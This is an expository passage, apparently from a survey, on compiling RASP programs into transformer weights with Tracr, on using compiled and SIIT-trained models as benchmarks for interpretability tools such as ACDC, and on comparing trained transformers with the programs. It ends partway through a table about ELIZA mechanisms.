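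In the fifth step, each variable gets dimensions in the residual stream that no other variable uses anywhere in the network. The subspaces are orthogonal, so a block that reads one variable picks up nothing from the others. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) attributes this requirement to RASP's categorical variables and true/false selectors. For example, if `is_x` shared a dimension with the code for index 2, a head that averages `is_x` would count the token at index 2 as an "x".

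The fraction model has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input embeddings, which consist of:

- the one-hot code for the token, including the start token and the letter "b", which is in the vocabulary but not in "xacx";
- the one-hot code for the index;
- a dimension that always holds 1, from which feed-forward blocks get their constants.

The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, and both start empty. The first feed-forward layer fills in `is_x`, the second attention layer fills in `frac_prevs`, and the final matrix reads the answer from `frac_prevs`.

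Up to this point, Tracr works in an intermediate language called Craft, in which every dimension has a label such as `is_x`. The sixth step turns the labelled blocks into plain matrices. It merges parallel blocks into one layer, splits each QK matrix into $W_Q$ and $W_K$ and each OV matrix into $W_V$ and $W_O$, and works out the network's dimensions.

Tracr compiles a program as written, including its mistakes. Lindner and colleagues give a program meant to check whether a string with several kinds of brackets is balanced. It keeps a separate running balance for each kind, so it accepts "({)}" because each kind balances by itself. This string is not valid Dyck-2, since the ")" comes while the "{" is still open, but the compiled network would accept it too.

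A correct program can also give wrong output when the architecture changes. By default, Tracr's heads can read from later positions, as in RASP, but an option restricts them to the current and earlier positions, as in GPT-style models. With this option, the two-line reversal program computes the length of "hey" as 1, 2 and 3 at successive positions, because its head averages the marks only up to the current position. This makes `length - indices - 1` equal 0 everywhere, so the program outputs "hhh".

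### What Tracr disallows

Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for all the tasks in the original RASP paper, but they had to rewrite a few of the programs to get around four restrictions.

A head can combine two selectors with "and" by adding their scores, but this doesn't work for "or". Suppose a head should select positions that either hold the same letter as the reading position or meet an unrelated condition B. Each position's score is the sum of a contribution from its letter and one from its B-variable. Two positions that both meet B must get equal scores even if one holds "h" and the other "l", so the two letters must contribute equally whatever letter the reading position holds. But when neither position meets B, the "h" must score higher if the reading position holds "h", and the "l" must score higher if it holds "l". No single matrix can meet both requirements.

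Lindner and colleagues chose not to automate the workaround of joining variables into pairs, partly because of the number of dimensions it would require and partly because the extra feed-forward blocks would break the one-to-one match between selectors and heads. They do allow combined conditions when both conditions use the same two variables, because a single table can then hold the result.

**Numerical queries and keys.** If the attending position held a number $q$ and another position held a number $k$, the score would be a multiple of $qk$ plus terms in $q$ or $k$ alone. For a given $q$, the score rises or falls steadily with $k$, so the largest or the smallest $k$ gets the highest score. Such a head can't select the position that holds 2 if others hold 1 and 3.

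A head whose selector is empty can put its attention on the start token. Without that token, the head would have to spread its attention over positions that the program does not select. Lindner and colleagues note that trained models sometimes use their own start token in a similar way.

Most transformers use layer normalization, which rescales the vector at each position before each layer reads it, but Tracr leaves it out. RMSNorm, a common variant, divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries. In the fraction model, "a" and the last "x" both end up with the value 1/2. The vector at the last "x" is longer because `is_x` is 1 there, so RMSNorm would change the two halves to 1.04 at "a" and 0.91 at "x", and a later layer could no longer detect that they were equal.

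The last restriction makes it hard to put a Tracr program into a current language model. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) lists further assumptions that don't hold for such models. RASP and Tracr assume absolute positions, but current models encode position by rotating the queries and keys. RASP and Tracr also assume that feed-forward layers can add constants, which the layers in current models often can't.

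### Other routes from rules to weights

*The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey, calls the direct translation of programs into network parameters "neural compilation". Some work in this area replaces RASP with another language.

*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) builds on production systems, an old architecture in symbolic AI. A production consists of a condition and an action: if certain variables have certain values, write certain values into other variables. The paper's task is to fill in a template from a single example. The prompt shows that "the program was translated by a compiler" becomes "translated (a compiler, the program)", and the network has to convert "my big dog was chased by a small black cat" in the same way. It should also be able to do this when random letters replace the English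 words. One compiler turns a program in the paper's language, PSL, into instructions for an abstract machine with symbolic queries, keys and values, and a second compiler turns these into weights. Matching queries with keys tests a production's condition, and the value vectors carry out its action. The network has no feed-forward layers because the task only requires copying symbols. Unlike a Tracr selector, a condition can involve several variables at once, but it can only test for exact matches. PSL can express any computable function. The network uses a special attention that reads from only one position, and Smolensky and colleagues emphasize that their results concern what transformers can compute, not what they learn.

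According to *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026), a program of depth $k$ in C-RASP, the counting dialect of RASP, can define a language if and only if a fixed-precision transformer of depth $k$ can recognize it. The transformer needs a width of about twice the number of variables in the program, possibly less with a denser encoding. In Tracr, by contrast, the width depends on how many values each categorical variable can take.

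Other researchers compile an interpreter instead of a single program. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou et al., 2023), the input sequence holds both the instructions and the memory, and a fixed number of layers, applied repeatedly, carries out the instructions. ALTA, the language of Shaw and colleagues, also has loops, but it stores the program's rules in the weights. *Loom*, a more recent design for looped transformers, keeps the state of its computer in a table of fixed size, while Percepta's interpreter produces a growing record of the execution. The heads in *Loom* produce inexact values, so one layer restores them to exactly 1 or −1 before the arithmetic. An interpreter is less useful than a compiled program for testing explanations, because its weights are the same whichever program it runs.

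Several compilers from 2025 and 2026 put programs into pretrained language models. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) train a pretrained model to implement an algorithm written in RASP. They did this with three algorithms and report that the training creates a subspace of the residual stream from which they can decode the RASP program's variables. Because gradient descent transfers the program, the result is not a compiled model in the strict sense, and they have to measure how well it matches the program.

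Sah adds new dimensions to the model and computes their weights directly, without training. The method stores a reference value with each value. Normalization multiplies both by the same unknown factor, so dividing one by the other recovers the original. In the fraction model, the dimension that always holds 1 could serve as the reference. After normalization it would hold 2.08 at "a" and 1.81 at the last "x". Dividing the normalized fractions, 1.04 and 0.91, by these values gives 1/2 at both positions. The networks have no division operation, so Sah approximates it with a sum of many units at different scales. He reports 99.2 percent accuracy on six-digit arithmetic for a 3-billion-parameter model from IBM and 100 percent for a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Fine-tuning the same models on 12,800 examples gave 42.2 and 61.7 percent. These results come from a preprint by one independent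 researcher.

A trained network can also be compiled into weights, even if it isn't a readable program. In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) trained a small network to write stories one character at a time and compiled it into 40 additional layers of a Qwen model. The Qwen model's number format represents whole numbers exactly only up to 256, so they limited the small network during training to sums within this range. In the runs they tested, the compiled version produced the same characters as the original. It needs one step per character, whereas an earlier system, which ran another story model on a processor compiled into the weights, needed about 25,000. The compiled weights come from an exact calculation, but nobody can read the procedure off the small network's 5.7 million whole-number weights, so there is no explanation to test.

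A language model can also write the weights without a compiler. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, and let them set a network's weights in code but not train it. All 26 runs with Claude Opus 5.5 reached 100 percent accuracy on 2,000 new examples per task. The agent usually translated a textbook algorithm into weights. For example, the network for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers applies a block of three ReLU units 1,000 times, each time replacing the pair with their difference and the smaller number.

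The evidence that the networks are correct comes from tests, and Mehta and colleagues warn that the networks could fail on inputs outside the task, such as numbers with more than three digits in the divisor task. To check that the networks were readable, they had a fresh session of the agent rebuild each one from a description of at most 200 words. All the rebuilt networks for the algorithmic tasks were fully accurate, but this is weak evidence of readability because the agent could solve these tasks without a description. The sizes of the rebuilt networks are more informative. They had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with 2,043 times for networks that the agent built without a description.

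### How compiled weights differ from trained ones

Compiled models have many idle dimensions. Tracr reserves a variable's dimensions in every layer, even if the program uses the variable only once. In the fraction model, nothing reads `is_x` after the second attention layer, and the dimensions for "a", "b" and "c" don't affect the result. Lindner and colleagues compressed the 14 dimensions into six by gradient descent without hurting performance. In trained language models, by contrast, Sah found that the residual stream vectors vary in every available direction. Clearing space for a new circuit would destroy information, so he widened the models instead.

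A compiled model also stores each variable in its own dimensions, whereas trained networks probably use the same dimensions for several features. A researcher can read `is_x` off a single number in the fraction model, but in a trained network that computes the same thing, `is_x` may be a direction that is not orthogonal to the other variables. A trained network may also encode a variable differently, for example as a single number instead of the program's one-hot code.

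Almost all of a compiled model's weights are zero. The OV matrix of the head that computes the fraction has 196 entries, and only one is nonzero. This sparsity depends partly on the choice of axes. If we rotated every vector in a Tracr model's residual stream and adjusted all the matrices to match, the outputs would stay the same but the matrices would fill with nonzero numbers. An entry-by-entry comparison of a trained network's weights with the compiled ones would therefore find hardly any agreement, even if both ran the same program.

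In compiled attention, the factor of 100 gives selected positions practically equal weights and the others almost zero. Trained heads can have such patterns, but they can also weight positions unevenly, as the head in the extracted sorting program does.

A compiled head also implements one selector, which compares one variable with one other variable. A trained head can combine several. Huang and colleagues translate a transformer with one layer and one head exactly into D-RASP, and the head's scores are the sum of four selectors, which compare tokens with tokens, tokens with positions, positions with tokens, and positions with positions. The head then copies both the tokens and the positions it reads from. The head in the fraction program compares only positions with positions, so a trained head would match it only if the other three selectors made no difference to where it reads.

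## Testing interpretability tools on compiled models

Researchers usually can't tell whether an interpretability tool has found the right mechanism, because they don't know the network's mechanism themselves. They do know the mechanism of a compiled model, because they wrote the program and the compiler labels which head or feed-forward layer computes each variable. They can therefore check the tool's output against the known mechanism. Lindner and colleagues compare interpretability research without such models to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape.

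Interpretability tools are usually tested against circuits that researchers found by hand in trained networks, and these circuits can be wrong or incomplete. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) checked the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 Small on 10,000 sentences by replacing one component's output at a time with its output on another sentence and counting how often the model's answer changed. Replacing a component in the circuit changed the answer 2.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 0.9 percent for components outside it, but some outside components had larger effects than some inside ones. Replacing the output of the first feed-forward layer changed the answer 99.9 percent of the time. The researchers who found the circuit had not studied this layer, so if a tool reports it as part of the circuit, we can't tell whether the tool or the hand-found circuit is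 wrong.

### ACDC on two compiled models

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), a procedure that searches a network for circuits. It treats the network as a graph whose nodes are the feed-forward layers and the queries, keys, values and outputs of the heads. An edge connects each node to every later node that can read its result. ACDC starts at the network's output and works backwards. At each node it cuts the incoming edges one at a time, replacing the value that passes along each edge, usually with the value from a run on a different input. If a cut moves the output further from the full network's output by less than a threshold, ACDC removes that edge for good.

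The edges that ACDC keeps are its proposed circuit. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 Small continues with a two-digit number above 17. For this task, ACDC kept 68 of the network's roughly 32,000 edges, and all 68 were in a circuit that other researchers had found by hand.

Conmy and colleagues also ran ACDC on two Tracr models, the one that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, whose circuit has 10 edges, and one that reverses a list, whose circuit has 15. At each threshold, they calculated the share of true edges that ACDC found and the share of false edges that it included. Plotting one share against the other gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) is 1 for a perfect tool and about 0.5 for random guessing. Scores can fall below 0.5 partly because they interpolate pessimistically between the points they measured.

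The table compares ACDC with Subnetwork Probing, which trains a mask that switches components off. For the three trained language models, the results are checked against a circuit found by hand.

| Network and task | ACDC, values from another input | ACDC, zeros | Subnetwork Probing, values from another input | Subnetwork Probing, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: share of "x" | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.829 |
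| Compiled: reversal | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.193 | 0.801 |
| Trained: Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.906 | 0.937 | 0.428 |
| Trained: later year | 0.853 | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Trained: name completion | 0.869 | 0.539 | 0.823 | 0.486 |

With zeros as the replacement values, ACDC recovered both compiled circuits perfectly. The same change lowered its score on all three trained models, and Subnetwork Probing shows the same reversal. A researcher who had only compiled models to experiment with would have chosen zeros, which work worse on language models. (The main text of Conmy and colleagues reports that ACDC beat both rival tools on the reversal model with values from another input. Their own table contradicts this, since the third tool, which ranks components by gradient, scored 0.577.)

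They don't explain the reversal, but the structure of compiled models suggests a reason. An idle component in a Tracr model adds exactly zero to the residual stream, so replacing its output with zeros changes nothing. Zeroing a working component removes its whole signal, including any part that is the same for every input. Replacing its output with the value from another input removes only what differs between the two. For example, all lists of four items have the same length, so swapping the length between two of them has no effect, and ACDC would cut the edge that carries it. Conmy and colleagues had a similar problem and had to randomize the position vectors in the replacement runs, because otherwise ACDC missed every component that depends only on position. In a trained network, zeros can produce values in later layers that no real input produces.

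### TracrBench

Two programs are too few to compare tools, and RASP programs take a long time to write. For *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) gave an early-2024 version of GPT-4 descriptions of 121 algorithms and had it write a RASP program for each. Only 49 of the programs were correct, so the researchers wrote the other 72 by hand.

A program had to pass five checks:

1. It compiles and runs without errors.
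2. It gives the right output on 1,000 random lists of up to ten items.
3. It passes Tracr's own validator.
4. Tracr turns it into weights without errors.
5. The resulting transformer gives the same outputs as the program on the same 1,000 lists.

Thurnherr and Scheurer then kept 20 programs as examples for the prompt and tested several language models on the other 101 tasks. The best, a later version of GPT-4 with five attempts per task, solved 57 (56 percent). When it wrote Python instead of RASP, it solved 96 percent. Its successes were mostly on easy programs, and weighting each task by the number of RASP functions in its program lowered the score to 0.29 out of 1. These results are from 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models.

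Most TracrBench programs use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, and the longest uses 43. The largest compiled network has 2.7 million parameters.

### What passing and failing mean

Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the dataset for testing tools but not for developing them, because compiled weights are much sparser than trained ones. In their view, a tool that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, but the reverse doesn't hold.

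Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled models "a minimum bar" for interpretability tools. Compiled models will always be simpler than trained ones and are more likely to fit researchers' existing ideas about transformers. Each variable in a compiled model also has its own axes in the residual stream, so a tool can do well just by reading single dimensions. Rotating the axes would remove this shortcut.

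A tool can fail on compiled models and still work on trained ones, so compiled models do not set a strict minimum bar. ACDC with values from another input scored at least 0.85 on the three language models but 0.200 on the compiled reversal. The search procedure did not cause the low score, since it found the whole circuit when run with zeros. Lindner and colleagues note that some methods might rely on features that compiled models lack. A failure on a compiled model is therefore a reason to look for the cause, since only some causes would also affect trained networks.

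### Compressing a compiled model

Researchers could rely more on these tests if compiled models looked more like trained ones. One difference is superposition, where several features share directions, which is probably common in trained networks. Lindner and colleagues tried to produce it by compressing a compiled model's residual stream into fewer dimensions.

They used a single matrix $W$, which for the fraction model has 14 rows and $d$ columns. Whenever a layer writes to the residual stream, the model multiplies the result by $W$, which turns 14 numbers into $d$. Whenever a layer reads, the model multiplies by the transpose $W^{\top}$, which recovers an approximation of the original 14. All layers share the same $W$, and all other weights stay frozen. Gradient descent adjusts only $W$, to minimize

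$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\text{loss}\big(f(x),\hat f_W(x)\big)+\sum_{i}\big(h_i(x)-\hat h_{W,i}(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the output of the compiled model, $h_i(x)$ is the output of its layer $i$, and hats mark the compressed model. The first term rewards correct answers. The second rewards the compressed model for matching the compiled model's output at every layer, so that it keeps the same computation. Each run took 300,000 training steps.

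The fraction model's error rose only when $d$ fell below six. Lindner and colleagues examined what an eight-dimensional version kept. The variables the task needs (the input dimension for "x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs`) mostly had their own directions. The dimensions for "a", "b" and "c", which the program never uses, were gone. The codes for the indices shared directions, which does little harm because only one index is active at each position. The input dimension for "x" and `is_x` also overlapped, presumably because they carry nearly the same information. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most, did not pick out the variables the task needs.

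The sorting program gave a different result. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the compiled model's averaged only about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to `target_pos`, the position each token should move to, which the compiled model stores as a one-hot code and the compressed model stores as a single number.

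After this change, the compiler's labels are no longer a reliable standard for scoring interpretability tools. A tool that correctly reports that the compressed network represents the target position by one number would be marked wrong, and a tool that reports a one-hot code would be marked right. Lindner and colleagues discovered the change only by examining the compressed network, so any corrected labels would themselves depend on an interpretation. The damage is limited in this case because the model still seems to compute a target position and then move tokens to it, so labels that only list the program's steps could still be valid. But compression isn't guaranteed to change only encodings, and it changed one here even though nearly all the weights were frozen and the loss penalized differences at each layer.

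Lindner and colleagues also consider such discrepancies useful for learning how networks tend to represent a computation. Gupta and colleagues object that compression doesn't make the model realistic, because components that are entirely zero stay zero.

### Training a network to keep a known circuit

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits. Gupta and colleagues trained them by gradient descent, using a compiled model to guide what the networks compute internally.

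The method extends interchange intervention training, which Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2022. The experimenter first pairs each component of the compiled model with one in the new network. Here, each compiled head gets a randomly chosen partner in the same layer, and each feed-forward layer is paired with the one in the same position. The new networks have up to four heads per layer, whereas the compiled ones usually have one or two, so some of the new heads have no partner.

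Training then swaps values between runs. In the fraction program, the first feed-forward layer computes `is_x`. On "xacx" it produces [1, 0, 0, 1], and the program outputs [1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2]. On "aaxx" it produces [0, 0, 1, 1]. If we run the compiled model on "xacx" but insert the `is_x` values from "aaxx", it outputs [0, 0, 1/3, 1/2]. We also run the new network on "xacx", replacing the output of its first feed-forward layer with the output from "aaxx". The training loss is the difference between the two models' outputs after the swap. The network can keep this loss low over many swaps only if its feed-forward layer carries the information that `is_x` carries in the program.

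Interchange training never intervenes on unpaired components, so they can end up doing part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues found that components outside the circuit often changed the output in networks trained this way. They therefore added a strictness loss, which swaps the values of an unpaired component and penalizes the network if its answer is no longer correct. A third loss rewards correct output without any swaps. They call the combination strict interchange intervention training, or SIIT.

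The detailed evaluation covered 16 of the compiled programs and the name-completion task. Each of the 16 networks had to match its compiled model after every swap in the validation data, and swapping an unpaired component could never change the answer. On further test data, swaps outside the circuit had almost no effect, with the largest changing 9 percent of the outputs in the fraction model.

This answer key is weaker than a compiled model's in two ways. First, in the network for the identity program, which returns its input unchanged, at least one component of the official circuit had no effect on the output, so a tool is penalized for correctly leaving it out. Second, the strictness loss lets an unpaired component contribute to the output as long as its contribution is constant, and it tested only one such component at a time. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all the components outside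 the circuit with their average outputs at once, the fraction model was never within 0.05 of the right answer, and the accuracy of the 14 classification models ranged from 63 to 100 percent. They attribute this to the severity of the intervention, which can push a network far from its normal range. That is plausible, but the circuit alone still does not always do the task.

For the models added later, the strictness loss swaps a random half of the unpaired components at the same time. This discourages unpaired components from acting as backups for one another.

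Gupta and colleagues measured realism in two ways:

- **Weights.** They compared histograms of the weights of networks for the fraction task. The KL divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ, was 6.87 between the compiled model and an ordinarily trained one, and 0.16 between the SIIT model and the ordinary one.
- **Behaviour under ACDC.** They removed the components that ACDC rejected at various thresholds and recorded the accuracy. Over five tasks, the results for compiled models had a correlation of 0.57 with those for ordinary models, and the results for SIIT models a correlation of 0.80.

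Both comparisons favour SIIT, but a histogram only shows how many weights of each size a network has, so two networks with the same histogram could compute the task in entirely different ways. The second comparison is more relevant for choosing tools, though it covers only one tool and a few small tasks.

The 86 programs are also less varied than their number suggests. GPT-4 wrote 26 of them, 59 come from TracrBench, and the remaining one is the name-completion circuit. Most of the TracrBench programs apply one function to each number, such as cubing it or checking whether it is prime. They need no attention head, so they can't test whether a tool finds connections between steps.

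### How the tools ranked

Gupta and colleagues ran five tools on the 16 main models and calculated an AUC over edges for each. They tested ACDC, Subnetwork Probing, and a version of Subnetwork Probing that masks edges instead of components. They also tested edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of cutting each edge, for all edges at once, and a version that smooths these estimates with integrated gradients.

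| Tool compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.555 |
| Subnetwork Probing on edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| Subnetwork Probing on components | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.00006 | 0.91 |

The effect size estimates the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC result scores higher than a randomly chosen result from the other tool, so 0.5 means no difference. ACDC was clearly better than plain edge attribution patching and Subnetwork Probing on components. The other two were close to it, and the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.31). Conmy and colleagues had found no clear winner between ACDC and Subnetwork Probing on a few test cases, but this larger set of networks with known circuits showed one.

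The training method may have influenced the ranking, however. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the SIIT models had very small gradients, possibly because they trained the models until every swap gave the right result. Subnetwork Probing and edge attribution patching depend on gradients, and ACDC does not. Part of ACDC's advantage could therefore come from the benchmark and disappear on language models. The good result for integrated gradients suggests that a gradient-based tool can still work when gradients are small.

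ACDC also did better on the compiled originals than on the SIIT models. Its score for finding components was at least as high on the originals in almost all cases, and its score for finding edges was at least as high in all but five. Testing only on compiled models would have made ACDC look better than it does on networks with more realistic weights.

### Benchmarks built on these models

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses SIIT to test a tool that decides whether two networks share a mechanism without identifying the mechanism. The networks' task is to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs, four that sort the list and two that count, and trained 100 variants of each.

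To compare two networks, the tool produces variants of each and measures how similar their internal vectors are. If the networks share a mechanism, a variant of one should on average be no closer to its own original than to the other network. The score is 1 if the tool can't distinguish the networks and 0 if it always can. Variants of the same program scored high. Different sorting programs averaged 0.43 when compared with each other, and sorting programs scored 0.01 against counting programs.

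The tool also gave sensible results on trained language models. Sun and Toneva ran it on the name-completion task with models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families by hand. However, the families also differ in their training, and the internal vectors could reflect that as well as the mechanism.

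*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for a later stage of the work, explaining what the parts of a circuit do. Gupta and colleagues had ruled out using InterpBench to score written explanations. The new benchmark adds descriptions of the components, derived from the RASP source, and scores AI agents' explanations against them. It covers 84 circuits with 163 annotated components.

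Making more of these networks is harder than compiling more programs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) used SIIT to train transformers on programs from TracrBench. Of the 30 programs selected, one did not compile within the time limit, and 21 yielded networks that did not reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs. The paper added the remaining eight to the benchmark. This selection probably favours programs that are easy to fit by gradient descent, so a tool's average score could be higher than it would be on all 30.

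## Comparing a trained transformer with the program

Compiled models and the networks in InterpBench contain a known program because researchers put it there. An ordinary transformer that learned the same task from examples might run that program, a different one, or no recognisable program. To find out, a researcher writes a program, works out how many layers and heads it needs, trains an ordinary transformer of that size on the task, and compares the two. They can agree in their outputs, attention patterns and responses to interventions.

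Comparing outputs rules out every program that gives a different answer from the network on at least one test input. For example, a network that sorts 2, 1, 2 correctly can't be using the one-line sorting program, which skips repeated numbers. But outputs can't distinguish programs that compute the same function, such as bucket sort and the program that counts smaller tokens (with its tie-break), which both sort every list over a fixed alphabet correctly.

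Attention patterns show which positions each head reads from, so they can be evidence against a program that moves information between other positions. They don't show what information a head moves or what the feed-forward layers do with it. A head that attends equally to the whole input could be finding its length, counting symbols for bucket sort, or computing the fraction of x's.

Interventions test the program's intermediate variables. Suppose we run the reversal program on "hello" but set the length to 4. Then `length - indices - 1` is [3, 2, 1, 0, -1], so the first four positions output "lleh" and the last position reads nothing. To try the same on a trained network, we can run it on a four-letter word and patch the output of its first-layer head into the run on "hello". If the first four outputs become "lleh", that head supplies the length. If they don't, the network is reversing words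 in some other way, even if its accuracy is high.

### Eight tasks at the size of the program

Weiss and colleagues compared outputs and attention patterns but did not intervene on the models. For each of eight tasks, they trained four transformers that differed only in their learning-rate settings. Each transformer had the number of layers and heads that the task's program needs, and was trained on 50,000 sequences of up to 100 tokens. On seven tasks, the best run got more than 99.5 percent of the output right. On the eighth, which was to list the distinct tokens of the input from most to least frequent, the best run got 96.0 percent right.

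The trained transformers' attention patterns mostly did not match those of the RASP programs. Judging by eye, Weiss and colleagues found a clear match on one task, the histogram with a beginning-of-sequence token. The trained head attended to the start token and to the positions holding the same letter, as the RASP program does to count. That program needs only one head, so the network had few other ways to do the task.

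On the reversal task, the trained transformer matched the program only in part. In the second layer, each position attended to the letter at the mirror-image position, as in the program. In the first layer, the program's head attends evenly to the whole word to compute its length, but the trained head put more weight on the last position. The index there is the length minus one, so the network presumably gets the length from that index instead of by averaging a mark at position 0 over the word. Both methods take one head, so network size can't distinguish them. An intervention might, because the program depends on the mark at position 0, while the trained head seems to depend on the last position.

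Weiss and colleagues also trained networks smaller than the programs require. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with a dash where the smaller network would have no layers or no heads.

| Task | Layers, heads | Full size | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, twice the heads | One head fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 2, 1 | 99.9 | 23.1 | 41.2 | – |
| Double histogram | 2, 2 | 99.0 | 40.5 | 83.5 | 73.5 |
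| Tokens by frequency | 3, 2 | 93.9 | 84.0 | 90.2 | 92.1 |
| Dyck-1 | 2, 1 | 99.3 | 96.9 | 96.4 | – |
| Dyck-2, with `select_best` | 3, 1 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 94.1 | – |
| Sorting | 2, 1 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.9 | – |
| Histogram, no start token | 1, 2 | 99.9 | – | – | 91.9 |

With one layer instead of two, accuracy on reversal drops sharply, as we would expect from the program. Accuracy on sorting hardly changes, because the one-layer networks seem to have found bucket sort. A drop shows only that training found no good solution at the smaller size, though one might exist. A success at the smaller size is more informative, because a one-layer network can't be running a two-layer program.

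Some of the small drops are hard to interpret because a network can score well on these tasks without doing everything the program does. In the frequency task, padding fills the output after the last distinct token. With an alphabet of 26, an input of 100 tokens has at least 74 padded positions, which a network can get right without ranking anything. In Dyck-1, the task with one kind of bracket, one layer is enough to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the program uses its second layer to check whether the depth was ever negative. The second layer changes the answer only on prefixes like "())(", where the depth is back at zero after an illegal bracket. Weiss and colleagues biased their bracket strings towards legal prefixes, so a network without this check could still score well.

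### Training on the program's attention patterns

To check that a trained transformer can carry out their programs at all, Weiss and colleagues trained three more networks on tasks that had failed the attention comparison: double histogram, sorting and tokens by frequency. They added a loss for the squared difference between the network's attention patterns and the program's, multiplied by 100 because it was otherwise too small to have much influence. The networks reached 99.9, 99.0 and 99.9 percent accuracy, and their attention resembled the program's.

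On tokens by frequency, this was well above the best ordinary run, which reached 96.0 percent. The extra loss may not explain all of the improvement, since these networks also trained for 250 passes over the data instead of 100.

Even these supervised networks may not be running the whole program, because the loss doesn't constrain the feed-forward layers. In the frequency network, the program needs only one of the two heads in each of the last two layers, so the loss doesn't constrain the other head either.

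### Networks that agree on brackets but not on attention

The Dyck networks of Weiss and colleagues gave the right answers, but their attention patterns didn't match the program's. Either the networks were running a different program, or attention patterns are poor evidence of which program a network runs. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies this question with a related task, in which a network reads the start of a balanced string with two kinds of brackets, nested at most four deep, and predicts the next bracket.

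The textbook method for matching brackets adds each opening bracket to the top of a stack and removes it when its partner arrives, so the next closing bracket has to match the one on top. An attention head can imitate this by attending to the last unmatched opening bracket, and Ebrahimi and colleagues reported such patterns in trained transformers in 2020.

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All of the networks predicted the closing bracket correctly at least 97 percent of the time, but most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack. To measure how much the patterns differed, Wen and colleagues trained each architecture from 40 random starting points and added up the squared differences between the attention patterns of pairs of networks. On one test string, this sum averaged 2.20 for networks with position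 information and 2.27 for networks without it. Pairs of purely random patterns averaged 2.85, so the patterns of two trained networks were only a little more alike than two random ones.

They also fixed the second layer's attention to be uniform, so that it could not pick out any bracket, and those networks still exceeded 99 percent. This can work if the first layer computes the type and depth of each bracket. An opening bracket then adds +1 to a slot for its type and depth, and the matching closing bracket adds −1 to the same slot. After "{()", the two round brackets cancel and only the slot for a curly bracket at depth 1 is nonzero, so the next closing bracket must be "}". Averaging over the whole input preserves this information, and the feed-forward layer decodes it. This is also a composition of simple steps that could be written in RASP, but its attention pattern does not depend on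 the brackets.

The cancelling is what matters. Let $u_y(x)$ be the vector that token $x$ contributes to the head's sum when token $y$ is reading. Wen and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions about the first layer and the normalization, a two-layer network can be optimal at every length only if

$$u_y(\text{opening bracket})+u_y(\text{its partner})=0$$

for every matching pair. Suppose that a pair left a remainder $r$. Inserting the pair $\beta$ times into a string would add $\beta r$ to the sum. Since the network rescales the sum to a fixed length, a large $\beta$ would drown out everything else, including the type of the last unmatched bracket, which the network needs for its answer. The condition limits how the contributions combine, but it leaves the attention pattern very free.

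There are two reasons to interpret the random-looking patterns cautiously. First, when Wen and colleagues made the first layer pass on only the type and depth of each bracket, the average difference fell to 0.24. Much of the variety therefore came from what the first layer was free to do, although the patterns still changed with the learning rate and with how the network encoded type and depth. Second, the trained networks did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, and Wen and colleagues concluded that they had not learned the correct parsing method. Some of the differences between networks could therefore be differences between shortcuts. Accuracy at these lengths improved with an extra training term that rewarded the network for giving the same answer when a balanced string was added to the front of the input.

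Individual weight matrices are no more reliable as evidence. Wen and colleagues prove that one can approximate any transformer by deleting weights from a much larger random transformer. Two networks that compute different functions can therefore have an identical matrix at some layer. They criticize methods that look at one component in isolation, and say their criticism does not contradict work on whole circuits.

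### Rival programs for a chatbot

Comparing a trained network with a single program shows only whether the two match. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen, 2024) describes several constructions for the same subtasks and tests which fit trained networks better. The task was ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from 1966. One of its templates matches any sentence with "you", then some words, then "me". It answers "It seems like you hate me" with "What makes you think I hate you?"

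ELIZA also has two kinds of memory. When a template matches again, ELIZA uses the next reply in that template's list. It stores sentences that contain "my" in a queue, and when no template matches, it returns to the oldest one.

Friedman and colleagues show that a transformer can match a template of $L$ symbols with $L$ layers. For three later steps, they describe two mechanisms each:

| Subtask | Mechanism A | Mechanism B |
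|---|---|---|
| Copy the user's words into the reply | Induction: find where the last few words occurred and copy what followed | Compute the position of the next word |
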